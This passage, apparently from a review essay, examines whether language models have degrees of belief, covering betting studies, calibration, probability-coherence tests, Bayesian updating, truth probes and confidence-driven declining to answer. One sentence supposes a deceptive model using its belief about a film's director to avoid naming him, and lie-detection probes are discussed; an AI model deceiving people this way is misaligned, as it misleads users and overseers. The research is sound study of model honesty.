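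Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number per case, between 0 and 1, that would predict all 16 responses. A single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were complicated enough, so they restricted the rule. For example, the probability of taking a bet could only rise, or only fall, as the number increased. They inferred the number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

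For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers per case brought no detectable improvement, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred number.

This partly answers Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about betting. The bets were hypothetical, but the strongest models' responses were consistent with the probabilities they stated. If a credence is whatever best predicts behaviour, these results are good evidence that the models have credences in these three areas. They are weaker evidence that a single internal state causes the behaviour, because 16 separate calculations from the same patient record could also give consistent results.

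Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute a credence to a single run instead of to the model in general. In the earlier reasoning-model example, a run whose working favoured Fincher might end with a credence of about 0.99 that he directed the film, and a run that favoured somebody else might end with 0.02.

### A belief about probability

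On the first three accounts, someone who is 70% sure of rain has an attitude of a certain strength towards the proposition that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue in *Belief about Probability* (2024) that she instead has an ordinary belief that the probability of rain is 70%. In their view, belief itself has no degrees.

The probability in question is evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After the first toss, the objective chance that the next one lands heads is either 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is still ½ for someone who hasn't seen the result. Similarly, "70%" can correctly describe how strongly a body of evidence supports the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club, even though who directed it is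 no longer a matter of chance.

Stated confidence is the best candidate for a degree of belief on this account. The model's "95%" is a claim about the probability that Fincher directed the film, so if the model believes that claim, its credence is 0.95. The 0.844 is the probability of a token, and the model needn't represent it as the probability of anything about Fincher. But this account assumes that the model can have beliefs, so whether models have degrees of belief now depends on whether they have beliefs at all.

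Many philosophers object that a small child can be fairly sure of something without understanding probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that having a credence requires some concept of chance, but deny that it requires a concept of evidence. Similarly, a child can believe that it is noon without knowing about time zones, even though whether she is right depends on time zones. Language models use words like "likely" fluently, but someone who doubts that they have beliefs will probably also doubt that they have the concept of chance.

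A second objection concerns people who know that their evidence settles a question but can't tell which way. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, develops an example in which Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number $2^{82{,}589{,}933} - 1$ is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but hasn't worked it out. A credence of 0.5 that the package has arrived seems reasonable. However, the digit follows from arithmetic that Amy knows, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Her credence of 0.5 therefore can't be a belief that the evidential probability is 0.5. (The digit is 1, because the last digits of powers of 2 repeat every four steps.)

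Lennertz replies that Amy accepts a probability of 50% without believing it. To accept a claim is to rely on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. For example, someone who thinks Einstein's theory is true can still use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. Amy can rely on the 50% when deciding whether to ask her neighbour to look for the package. Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence. If it doesn't, Amy only acts as though she had a credence of 0.5.

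Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who knows that a drug has left him unable to interpret the data. They suggest that a credence of ½ in rain may be correct on his total evidence, which includes the fact about the drug.

Language models are often in Amy's position. A model that has to name the digit without writing out any working may have learned all the arithmetic it needs and still have good reason to say 50%. If acceptance is enough for a credence, the 50% is the model's credence only if the model relies on it for something. A researcher would then have to check how the model uses the number, as the first three accounts also require.

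### From calibration to credence

Calibration might seem to show that a model has credences without settling which account is right. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. The best explanation of this match is that the model has internal states of confidence, which the numbers express.
3. So the model probably has credences.

The first premise is true of some signals in some models, such as the sample frequencies of pre-trained models that answer immediately. The second premise is much harder to defend, because there are several ways to be calibrated without having any states of confidence.

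The simplest way to be calibrated is to give the overall frequency as the confidence every time, like the forecaster who always said 0.6. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved more generally, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still give chances of rain that are calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent who knows her method controls the weather.

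The forecaster has to choose some of her forecasts at random. Otherwise the opponent could make it rain whenever she announced a chance below 50% and keep it dry whenever she announced 50% or more. If she chooses at random, he can't predict which number she will announce.

Foster later published a simpler version of the method. Suppose the forecaster can announce 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each. If one of these numbers roughly matches its record, she announces it again. If none does, it must have rained too often after 0% and too rarely after 100%. So there must be two neighbouring numbers, such as 30% and 40%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. She announces one of the two at random.

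Rain improves her record for 40% if she announced 40%, but worsens her record for 30% if she announced 30%. A dry day does the opposite. If she chooses between the two numbers at random with the right odds, the gains and losses nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. Over many days, her average error shrinks to about the size of the steps on her scale, so finer steps reduce it further.

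The theorem shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about what is being forecast. But the forecaster's method depends on learning each day whether it rained. A language model with fixed weights gets no feedback on its answers as it works through a list of questions, so it can't use this method, and the theorem doesn't explain how language models come to be calibrated on new questions.

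Stephanie Lin and colleagues make a point that is harder to dismiss, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. A model that had read many posts by careful film historians might write "I'm fairly sure" wherever they would. But imitation calibrates a model only if the model is right roughly as often as the people it imitates. Suppose the historians answer 95% of questions about silent films correctly, and the model answers only 60% correctly. If it copied their confidence, it would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. So if a model is calibrated on questions where it does much worse than people, either the model or its training must have adjusted its confidence to match its own accuracy.

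Training is already a good explanation of why a pre-trained model's token probabilities are calibrated. Training raises the model's log score, which simple miscalibration would lower, and this explanation doesn't involve belief. Someone who thinks that models have credences could reply that training explains why calibration arose, while credences explain how the model produces it, just as natural selection and optics both help to explain why eyes work. Even if that is true, calibration gives no extra reason to think that the credences exist.

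Discrimination is harder to fake than calibration. The constant forecaster has the same confidence in her right answers as in her wrong ones, and Foster and Vohra's theorem doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will give higher chances of rain on rainy days than on dry ones. If a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones on questions it hasn't seen before, its confidence must reflect some information about the individual questions.

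Something can carry information without having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow doesn't know anything. Similarly, a simple program could count how often a film's title appears online and give high confidence to a model's answers about famous films. Its scores would probably separate the right answers from the wrong ones quite well, even though the program would have no beliefs about who directed the films.

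Calibration isn't necessary for credences either. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people are often overconfident on hard general-knowledge questions, so poor calibration in a language model is weak evidence that it has no credences.

### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues have a different reason to doubt that pre-trained models have beliefs. They grant that a model may represent the world, but deny that every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen, but someone who only imagines it has not.

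A different standard applies to a pre-trained model's internal states. Their function is to help predict text, so they are defective only if they make the predictions worse. If most writers credited Fight Club to the wrong director, a state that favoured the wrong name would help prediction and so wouldn't be defective. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that builds up a detailed picture of the world. A simpler but inaccurate picture might lead to better predictions, in which case its inaccuracy wouldn't be a defect.

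Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a related argument, that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. They say this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, but people track the truth about many things because that is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this, because their claim is about what makes a state defective, and a state can track the truth without being defective when it is false. But the comparison with natural selection is a problem for them too, because they need to explain why training on text couldn't produce states that are supposed to be true if selection for reproduction could produce them in humans.

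They think later training can give a model beliefs. When human raters reward truthful replies, training selects internal states partly because they help make replies truthful, so truth can become part of what those states are for. Connecting a model to a camera could have a similar effect. So could pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true, but not on text that merely happened to be true.

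Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection to this themselves. Raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If the raters think that James Cameron directed Fight Club, training will teach the model to name him as the director. Hofweber and colleagues leave the objection open, but note that human perception raises a similar problem, since our senses show us how things appear, which may not be how they are.

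The objection is weaker against training that uses automatic checks. A unit test runs the code, so a rater's mistaken opinion doesn't affect the result. For factual questions, the check is usually an answer key, which people also wrote, though perhaps more carefully than a rater judges each reply.

Training a model on ratings or rewards tends to worsen the calibration of its token probabilities. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the same training can also make the model's states aim at truth, which makes it more likely to have beliefs. The models with the best-calibrated token probabilities would then often be the least likely to have beliefs.

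### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence. Researchers usually search for such states by training a probe on the model's internal vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy. The probe's readings should mostly be right on settled questions whose answers the model ought to know, and if they are credences, they should do well on a proper score such as the Brier score. Otherwise the state being read can't help explain the model's success. Lewis's charitable interpreter would instead look for the beliefs that are reasonable given the model's training, including reasonable mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is impractical, because it is hard to say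 which mistakes a model should make after reading most of the high-quality internet.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties can coincide with truth on the test questions. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that looked very accurate, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

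The second requirement is coherence. If the probe gives a confidence of 0.8 that Fincher directed Fight Club, it should give about 0.2 that he didn't, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change either number. Its numbers should also be coherent for combinations, such as "Fincher directed Fight Club and Paris is in France". But a state can be coherent without being a belief, since a model could consistently represent what is true in a novel.

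The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same way of reading the state should work for every subject. A probe trained on cities and numbers could then show what a model thinks about a job applicant, where nobody has an answer key. There is weak evidence that current models fail this test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think that better tools might still find a uniform state. Uniformity isn't enough either, since a state that tracked how familiar a sentence sounded might work the same way for every subject.

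The last requirement is that the model uses the state to produce its text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. But models also use states that aren't beliefs. For example, changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is", but a representation of grammatical number isn't a belief about people.

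It is also hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. A belief that David Fincher directed Fight Club would help an honest model to name him and a deceptive one to avoid naming him. Kumaran and colleagues found an assessment stored after a model's answer, and changing it changed the confidence the model stated, so it meets part of the requirement that a belief be used. To count as a belief about Fincher, the assessment should also affect other things the model does.

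The requirements are meant to work together. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no state in a model meets them, it probably isn't very useful to say the model has beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on their view that a single verbal report isn't enough, and examines whether the explanations models give for their choices are connected to how they behave.

### Plausible but unproven

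Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They think the question matters because researchers mean it literally when they say a model is confident. Researchers say they want honest models that report their own confidence accurately, and they worry that a calibrated model might only be imitating someone. Imitation would be good enough if they only wanted a useful number. So if models have no credences, every statement that a model is 90% sure of something is false, however well calibrated the 90% is.

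They give little weight to what models say about themselves. A model trained on human text would learn to write "I'm 95% sure" whether or not it had any credences, so the statement is poor evidence that it has them. They leave open that such reports might count as evidence in the right circumstances.

Keeling and Street think a better argument would start from what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Perhaps the best explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are, but the ability alone doesn't establish this, because the model might instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

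Probes provide some further support, because they can use a model's internal vectors to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model has some attitude towards what the sentence says. Keeling and Street point out that the attitude needn't be belief, since a probe could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

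Smolin and Wilder's later results help with this last doubt. The number they inferred predicted well which bets the strongest models take at different odds. A state that recorded only "true" or "false" would not predict this. But they inferred the number from the models' outputs, so their results don't identify a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, which is an internal state that causes the behaviour.

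*Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) critically examines debunking arguments against AI mentality in general. It contrasts inflationists, who accept at least some claims that models have mental states, with deflationists, who are more sceptical and often warn that treating models like people can lead to misplaced trust. The argument about self-reports is a debunking argument because it explains a model's "I'm 95% sure" by its training on human text. If that explanation is right, the statement is not good evidence of a credence, but the model could still have one.

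## Whether the numbers obey the laws of probability

A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed Fight Club should be 30% sure that he didn't. If she is 50% sure that he didn't, her credences are incoherent, meaning they break the axioms of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein include coherence among their requirements for a belief-like state. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the correct answers, by comparing a model's numbers with each other.

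### Why credences should be coherent

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence based on accuracy. As Hofweber and colleagues present it, someone who aims at truth wants her credences to be close to 1 in true propositions and close to 0 in false ones. Adding up the squared gaps, as in the Brier score, gives her total error:

| Credence that he did, and that he didn't | Error if he did | Error if he didn't |
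|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair has the lower error in both cases, so she can tell, without knowing who directed the film, that she should change her credences. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. No other pair is more accurate than the coherent pair in both cases. Moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, for example, would lower the error to 0.18 if Fincher directed the film but raise it to 0.98 if he didn't.

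Someone who bets on incoherent probabilities can also lose money. If she pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Fincher directed the film, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if he didn't, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

The accuracy argument applies only to someone who aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models trained to be truthful, but not to pre-trained models. It is also an argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, and people's often don't. In the conjunction fallacy, for instance, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone.

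### Comparing answers to separate prompts

Softmax makes the probabilities of "Yes", "Probably" and "No" sum to 1 even in a model with random weights, so the sum isn't evidence of coherent credences. A test of coherence has to compare separate prompts, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Did somebody other than Fincher direct Fight Club?" If the normalised credence is 0.953 for the first, it should be 0.047 for the second, but softmax also allows it to be 0.3.

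Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to state the probabilities of events such as rain or cold weather on a random day in England. They used 24 pairs of events, and separate prompts for each event, for both together, for either, and for one without the other. One of the rules they tested was

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

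If the probability of rain is 0.5 and the probability of cold without rain is 0.2, the probability of rain or cold must be 0.7.

The models broke such rules in the same systematic way people do. The total tended to rise further above zero the more a rule's added terms outnumbered its subtracted ones. Larger models' totals were closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, in which people have coherent probabilities but shift them towards 0.5 when they report them. Suppose a model multiplies each probability by 0.8 and adds 0.1. The three probabilities in the weather example become 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the total is 0.10 instead of 0. Testing only whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 would miss this distortion, because 0.7 and 0.3 would become 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to 1.

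On this explanation, a model could have coherent credences and report them badly. The results don't establish this, because they also fit a rival theory in which random noise distorts the reports. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would break the rules in the same direction, even though it had no coherent credences to distort.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of real events with ten rules, including negation, conjunction and conditional probability. It measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model failed a check if this profit was at least 0.01, about what a trader could guarantee from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for two parties when exactly one will win. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but the guaranteed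 profit from those forecasts is about 0.057.

One study tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them on 5,000 groups of related questions. More coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including those for conditional probability, but weak for others.

Paleka and colleagues then built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to agree with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules the program used, but not on other rules, and they didn't become more accurate. Coherence and accuracy may therefore go together because better models have more of both.

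### Current models

The seven models that Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested are much newer. In one of his examples, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will not close. The newspaper may be careful or careless, and the prompt gives its track record and what other sources say. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is

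$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

This is the law of total probability. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate prompt, then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer its other probabilities implied. A model can pass this test with inaccurate probabilities if they are consistent with each other.

He measured the gap in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which for a choice between two tokens is the gap between their logits. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate gaps that persisted from those that came and went with the wording. The hardest questions described the evidence only in words and concerned several linked claims:

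| Model | Average gap, all 90 questions | Average gap, hardest questions | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
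| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over a smaller set of questions, so it can be larger than the average gap.)

The two most coherent models gave probabilities that were inconsistent by less than 2 percentage points on average. A gap of 0.80, by contrast, is the difference between 0.50 and 0.69. All seven models usually passed a simpler test, which checks that the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1. Models that reasoned more did not tend to be more coherent. DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 400.

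Larger gaps correlated with less accurate answers in every model (0.40 to 0.62). This is partly automatic, because when two estimates of the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The direct answer was slightly more often the more accurate of the two, but this did not hold in every model when the gap was large. Neither is therefore always the better guide to what the model has computed.

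These results are good evidence that the best current models can state coherent probabilities. They are weaker evidence about credences, because the prompts contained the information needed to calculate each answer. All seven models had average gaps of at most 0.055 when the prompts gave every number and concerned a single unknown, but a spreadsheet with the right formulas would have had no gaps. The test also covers only stated probabilities, so a model that passes it could still have incoherent token probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and its negation.

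Developers can also train models directly for coherence. Potash designed his test with Scientist AI in mind, a LawZero system whose training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. If such a system became coherent, the penalty would explain why, much as the log score explains why pre-trained models are calibrated.

### Whether confidence moves with the evidence

Bayes' rule extends coherence to changes in credence over time. Suppose someone's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. She then reads a review that is twice as likely to exist if he directed the film as if he didn't. Her odds should double to 14 to 3, a credence of about 0.82.

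*From Evidence to Belief* tested whether confidence moves in the right direction, though not whether it moves by the right amount. The researchers gave models science questions with different kinds of text and recorded their average stated confidence:

| Text supplied with the question | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| Evidence for the right answer | 0.943 | 0.986 |
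| The same, plus sentences contradicting half of it | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| Evidence that conflicts with the right answer | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should, but irrelevant text lowered it by 0.14 in GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.06 in GPT-4o. Contradictions had almost no effect when good evidence was also present, possibly because the models could already produce the right answers and disregard the false sentences.

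The test is flawed because the models answered again each time and rated their confidence in the new answer, whereas Bayes' rule applies to a single proposition. On mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. If the model had adopted the wrong answers the text suggested, its credence in the right ones could have fallen, as Bayes' rule requires of someone who trusts the text. A better test would measure the model's confidence in one fixed answer, such as "Fincher", before and after it receives the evidence.

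Hofweber and colleagues doubt that Bayes' rule applies to current language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. This view seems too strict for text in a prompt, because they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a model that receives a film's credits is in a similar position.

### Learning from invented data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested updating with data that the models generated themselves. Suppose a forecaster sees a coin of unknown bias land heads twice and tails once, and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. She would raise this to 0.667 after another heads and lower it to 0.5 after tails. If she only imagines the next toss, her prediction for the one after it should on average stay the same, and it does:

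$$0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

Under the martingale property, a model's current probability equals the average of its probabilities after each possible next outcome, weighted by how likely it considers each outcome. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, then moves to 0.75 if it generates a toss of heads and 0.5 if it generates tails. Its average would be 0.65, so it would on average have become more confident in heads by making up a toss, which gives it no information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

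The model's token probabilities would be consistent with each other in this case. It would give heads a probability of 0.6 on the fourth toss and 0.65 on the fifth, a good prediction for some sequences. It is a mistake here only because the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so both should have the same probability.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with artificial data. The martingale property held when the models generated short sequences, but on longer ones the predictions drifted. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. If a drug company used such a model to fill in results for the last 50 patients of a 100-patient trial, the predictions could depend on which patient the model started with.

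The drift is evidence that a model's samples are not draws from a stable belief about the coin. It is weaker evidence that the model predicts text badly, because sequences in real documents often have a trend or pattern, and drifting predictions may fit them well.

### Models trained on controlled text

Ordinary training text is too large and varied for anyone to check its coherence. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson avoided this problem by writing the text themselves, in an artificial language where each sentence ranks one of 200 items before or after another. They made 60 sets of texts, each by 15 simulated authors who were individually consistent but disagreed with one another, and trained a small model on each set. They measured a model's degree of belief that one item ranks before another by the probability it gave to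 "before" as the missing word between them.

The pre-trained models were incoherent, although every text they were trained on was consistent. For example, their degrees of belief changed when the same evidence came in a different order. They passed the test of negation, but they could hardly have failed it, because "before" and "after" were alternatives for the same blank and softmax kept their probabilities from summing to more than 1.

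Some models also broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, which require the credence that *a* ranks before *c* to be at least the product of the credences that *a* ranks before *b* and that *b* ranks before *c*. Betz and Richardson note that this requirement isn't a law of probability. Suppose three authors rank the items *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two thirds put *a* before *b*, two thirds put *b* before *c*, and one third put *a* before *c*. One third is less than the required four ninths, so a model whose credences matched these shares exactly would be coherent but still break the constraint.

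Betz and Richardson then had each model write new texts, starting from its strongest beliefs, and trained it on a selection of these texts mixed with some of the original text. During 300 rounds of this self-training, the models became less sensitive to the order of evidence and broke fewer constraints. When the models next received a statement that contradicted what all the authors had agreed on, they came to accept it and adjusted related beliefs in roughly the right direction. Betz and Richardson describe the models as "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Models that trained on the new statement without continuing to write their own texts became highly incoherent.

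The experiment shows that next-token training doesn't rule out coherence, at least in small models with a very simple language. The models may not have achieved coherence on their own, though, because the researchers designed the self-training to draw out the consequences of strong beliefs and reinforce them.

Hofweber and colleagues summarize a related 2024 experiment by Peter Hase and others, who trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, but the available methods for changing its beliefs fell far short of ideal Bayesian updating. Hofweber and colleagues take the first result as evidence that norms of rationality influence the model. However, a model that only matched its training text would give the same result.

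### Three readings of incoherence

One interpretation is that incoherent models have no credences. If a model gives 0.7 to a proposition and 0.5 to its negation, its credence in the proposition could be 0.7 or 0.5, depending on whether we ask about the proposition or its negation, and perhaps neither number measures anything. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 1.5 percentage points leaves little doubt about which credence to attribute to it, if it has one, whereas a gap between 0.50 and 0.69 leaves much more.

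Another reading is that models have credences and are irrational, as people often are. People and models show a similar pattern of errors, which fits this reading, but the similarity could also arise because the models learned from text that people wrote.

Hofweber and colleagues raise the third possibility, that an incoherent model may have accurately learned incoherent text. People ought to have coherent credences because they learn about a world without contradictions, but a language model learns from writers who contradict each other. Suppose 80% of the writers who answer "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" say yes, while "Did somebody else direct it?" comes up mostly on a forum for conspiracy theorists, where 40% say yes. A perfect predictor of this text would give "Yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first question and 0.4 after the second. These add up to more than 1 because different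 groups of writers answer the two questions. If the same writers answered both, and each was consistent, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, even though the writers disagreed with each other.

Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on text of known coherence to find out whether the training text is responsible for the incoherence. They say that if a model trained only on consistent text still had inconsistent beliefs, the inconsistency would be a failure of rationality. But it could also mean that the model had learned the text badly or had no beliefs at all. Betz and Richardson's pre-trained models don't answer the question either, because the writers of their training texts disagreed with one another.

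Telling whether a model has irrational credences or none at all requires evidence of how the numbers it gives relate to its behavior. Someone with conflicting credences of 0.7 and 0.5 will normally change one of them when a friend points out the conflict, and will then bet differently. A researcher could show a model its two conflicting answers about Fincher, ask it to reconsider, and offer it bets on related questions in the same conversation. If the model revised one number and its bets changed to match, it would be reasonable to say that the model had been irrational. If it revised the number but kept betting as before, there would be much less reason to call either number a credence.

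## Whether an internal confidence state guides what models do

To test whether a model's confidence affects its behaviour, researchers can study when it declines to answer. This behaviour is simple, and people who can skip a question with little penalty usually do so when they are unsure. Researchers can look for the state behind the decision in the model's internal vectors, then change the vectors and see whether the decision changes too.

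### What truth probes detect

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal vector as input and outputs a number from 0 to 1. To train one, researchers give the model sentences labelled true or false, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and take its internal vector at the end of each sentence. They then adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels. The probe never receives the sentence, so it can succeed only if the vector contains information related to truth.

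In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's open model LLaMA 30B, using seven sets of sentences about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, and was between 81% and 83% on general science facts.

On negated science facts, the probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that always ignored the word "not" would be right about 18% of the time, because it would get the negation wrong whenever it got the original right. The results are consistent with the probes ignoring "not" about two thirds of the time. Adding the original science facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

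More varied sentences might produce better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the labels are also a problem. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected what people commonly believe would therefore do as well as one that detected what the model takes to be true. Both would give a high reading for "Fincher directed Fight Club", for example.

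Burns and colleagues avoided labels by training a probe on pairs of sentences, each consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them $p^+$ and $p^-$, its penalty is

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, as coherent credences should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. However, a probe can avoid any penalty by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the vectors to prevent this, but the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests still consistently did it.

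Even a probe that avoided this problem wouldn't measure credences. If a model were 70% sure of a statement, outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 would incur a penalty of 0.09, while 1 and 0 would incur none. The training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, however unsure the model is.

A probe may extract accurate probabilities from a model that never uses them, so researchers also need to find out what the model uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions, but the reversed predictions aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original ones.

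Researchers have more recently trained probes to detect confidence as well as truth. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the activation vector just before Gemma 3 27B answers a multiple-choice question. These explained up to 58% of the variation in the model's token confidence and up to 39% in its stated confidence. But a probe trained to detect whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The vector therefore contained much more information about how confident the model would be than about whether it would be right.

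### Confidence first, then a chance to decline

Kumaran and colleagues used these probes in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer. One of their questions was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and the obviously unrelated "Golden Gate".

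In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded each model's token confidence in its choice after temperature scaling (temperature 4.1 for GPT-4o). In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt let the model decline, so the confidence scores couldn't simply reflect a decision to decline.

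In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to be chosen if no answer was clearly correct. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o chose the fifth option for 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o declined about half the time when its confidence in the first phase was about 77%. That would be the right threshold for someone who gains one point for a right answer and loses 3.3 for a wrong one. But the model didn't apply this threshold strictly. By the fitted curve, it would decline about 27% of questions at 97% confidence and answer about 27% at 57% confidence.

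The other three models also declined more often when they were less confident, although their thresholds differed widely:

| Model | Questions declined | Confidence at which it declined half the time | AUROC of token confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 0.681 | 0.559 |
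| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 0.703 | 0.604 |

(The AUROC of 0.90 given earlier for GPT-4o comes from the questions used to fit its temperature. On the questions in the experiment itself, it was 0.746.)

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether something other than confidence could explain GPT-4o's decisions. They measured how often it got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and features of the question's topic and wording. In a statistical model that included confidence and all of these measures, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other.

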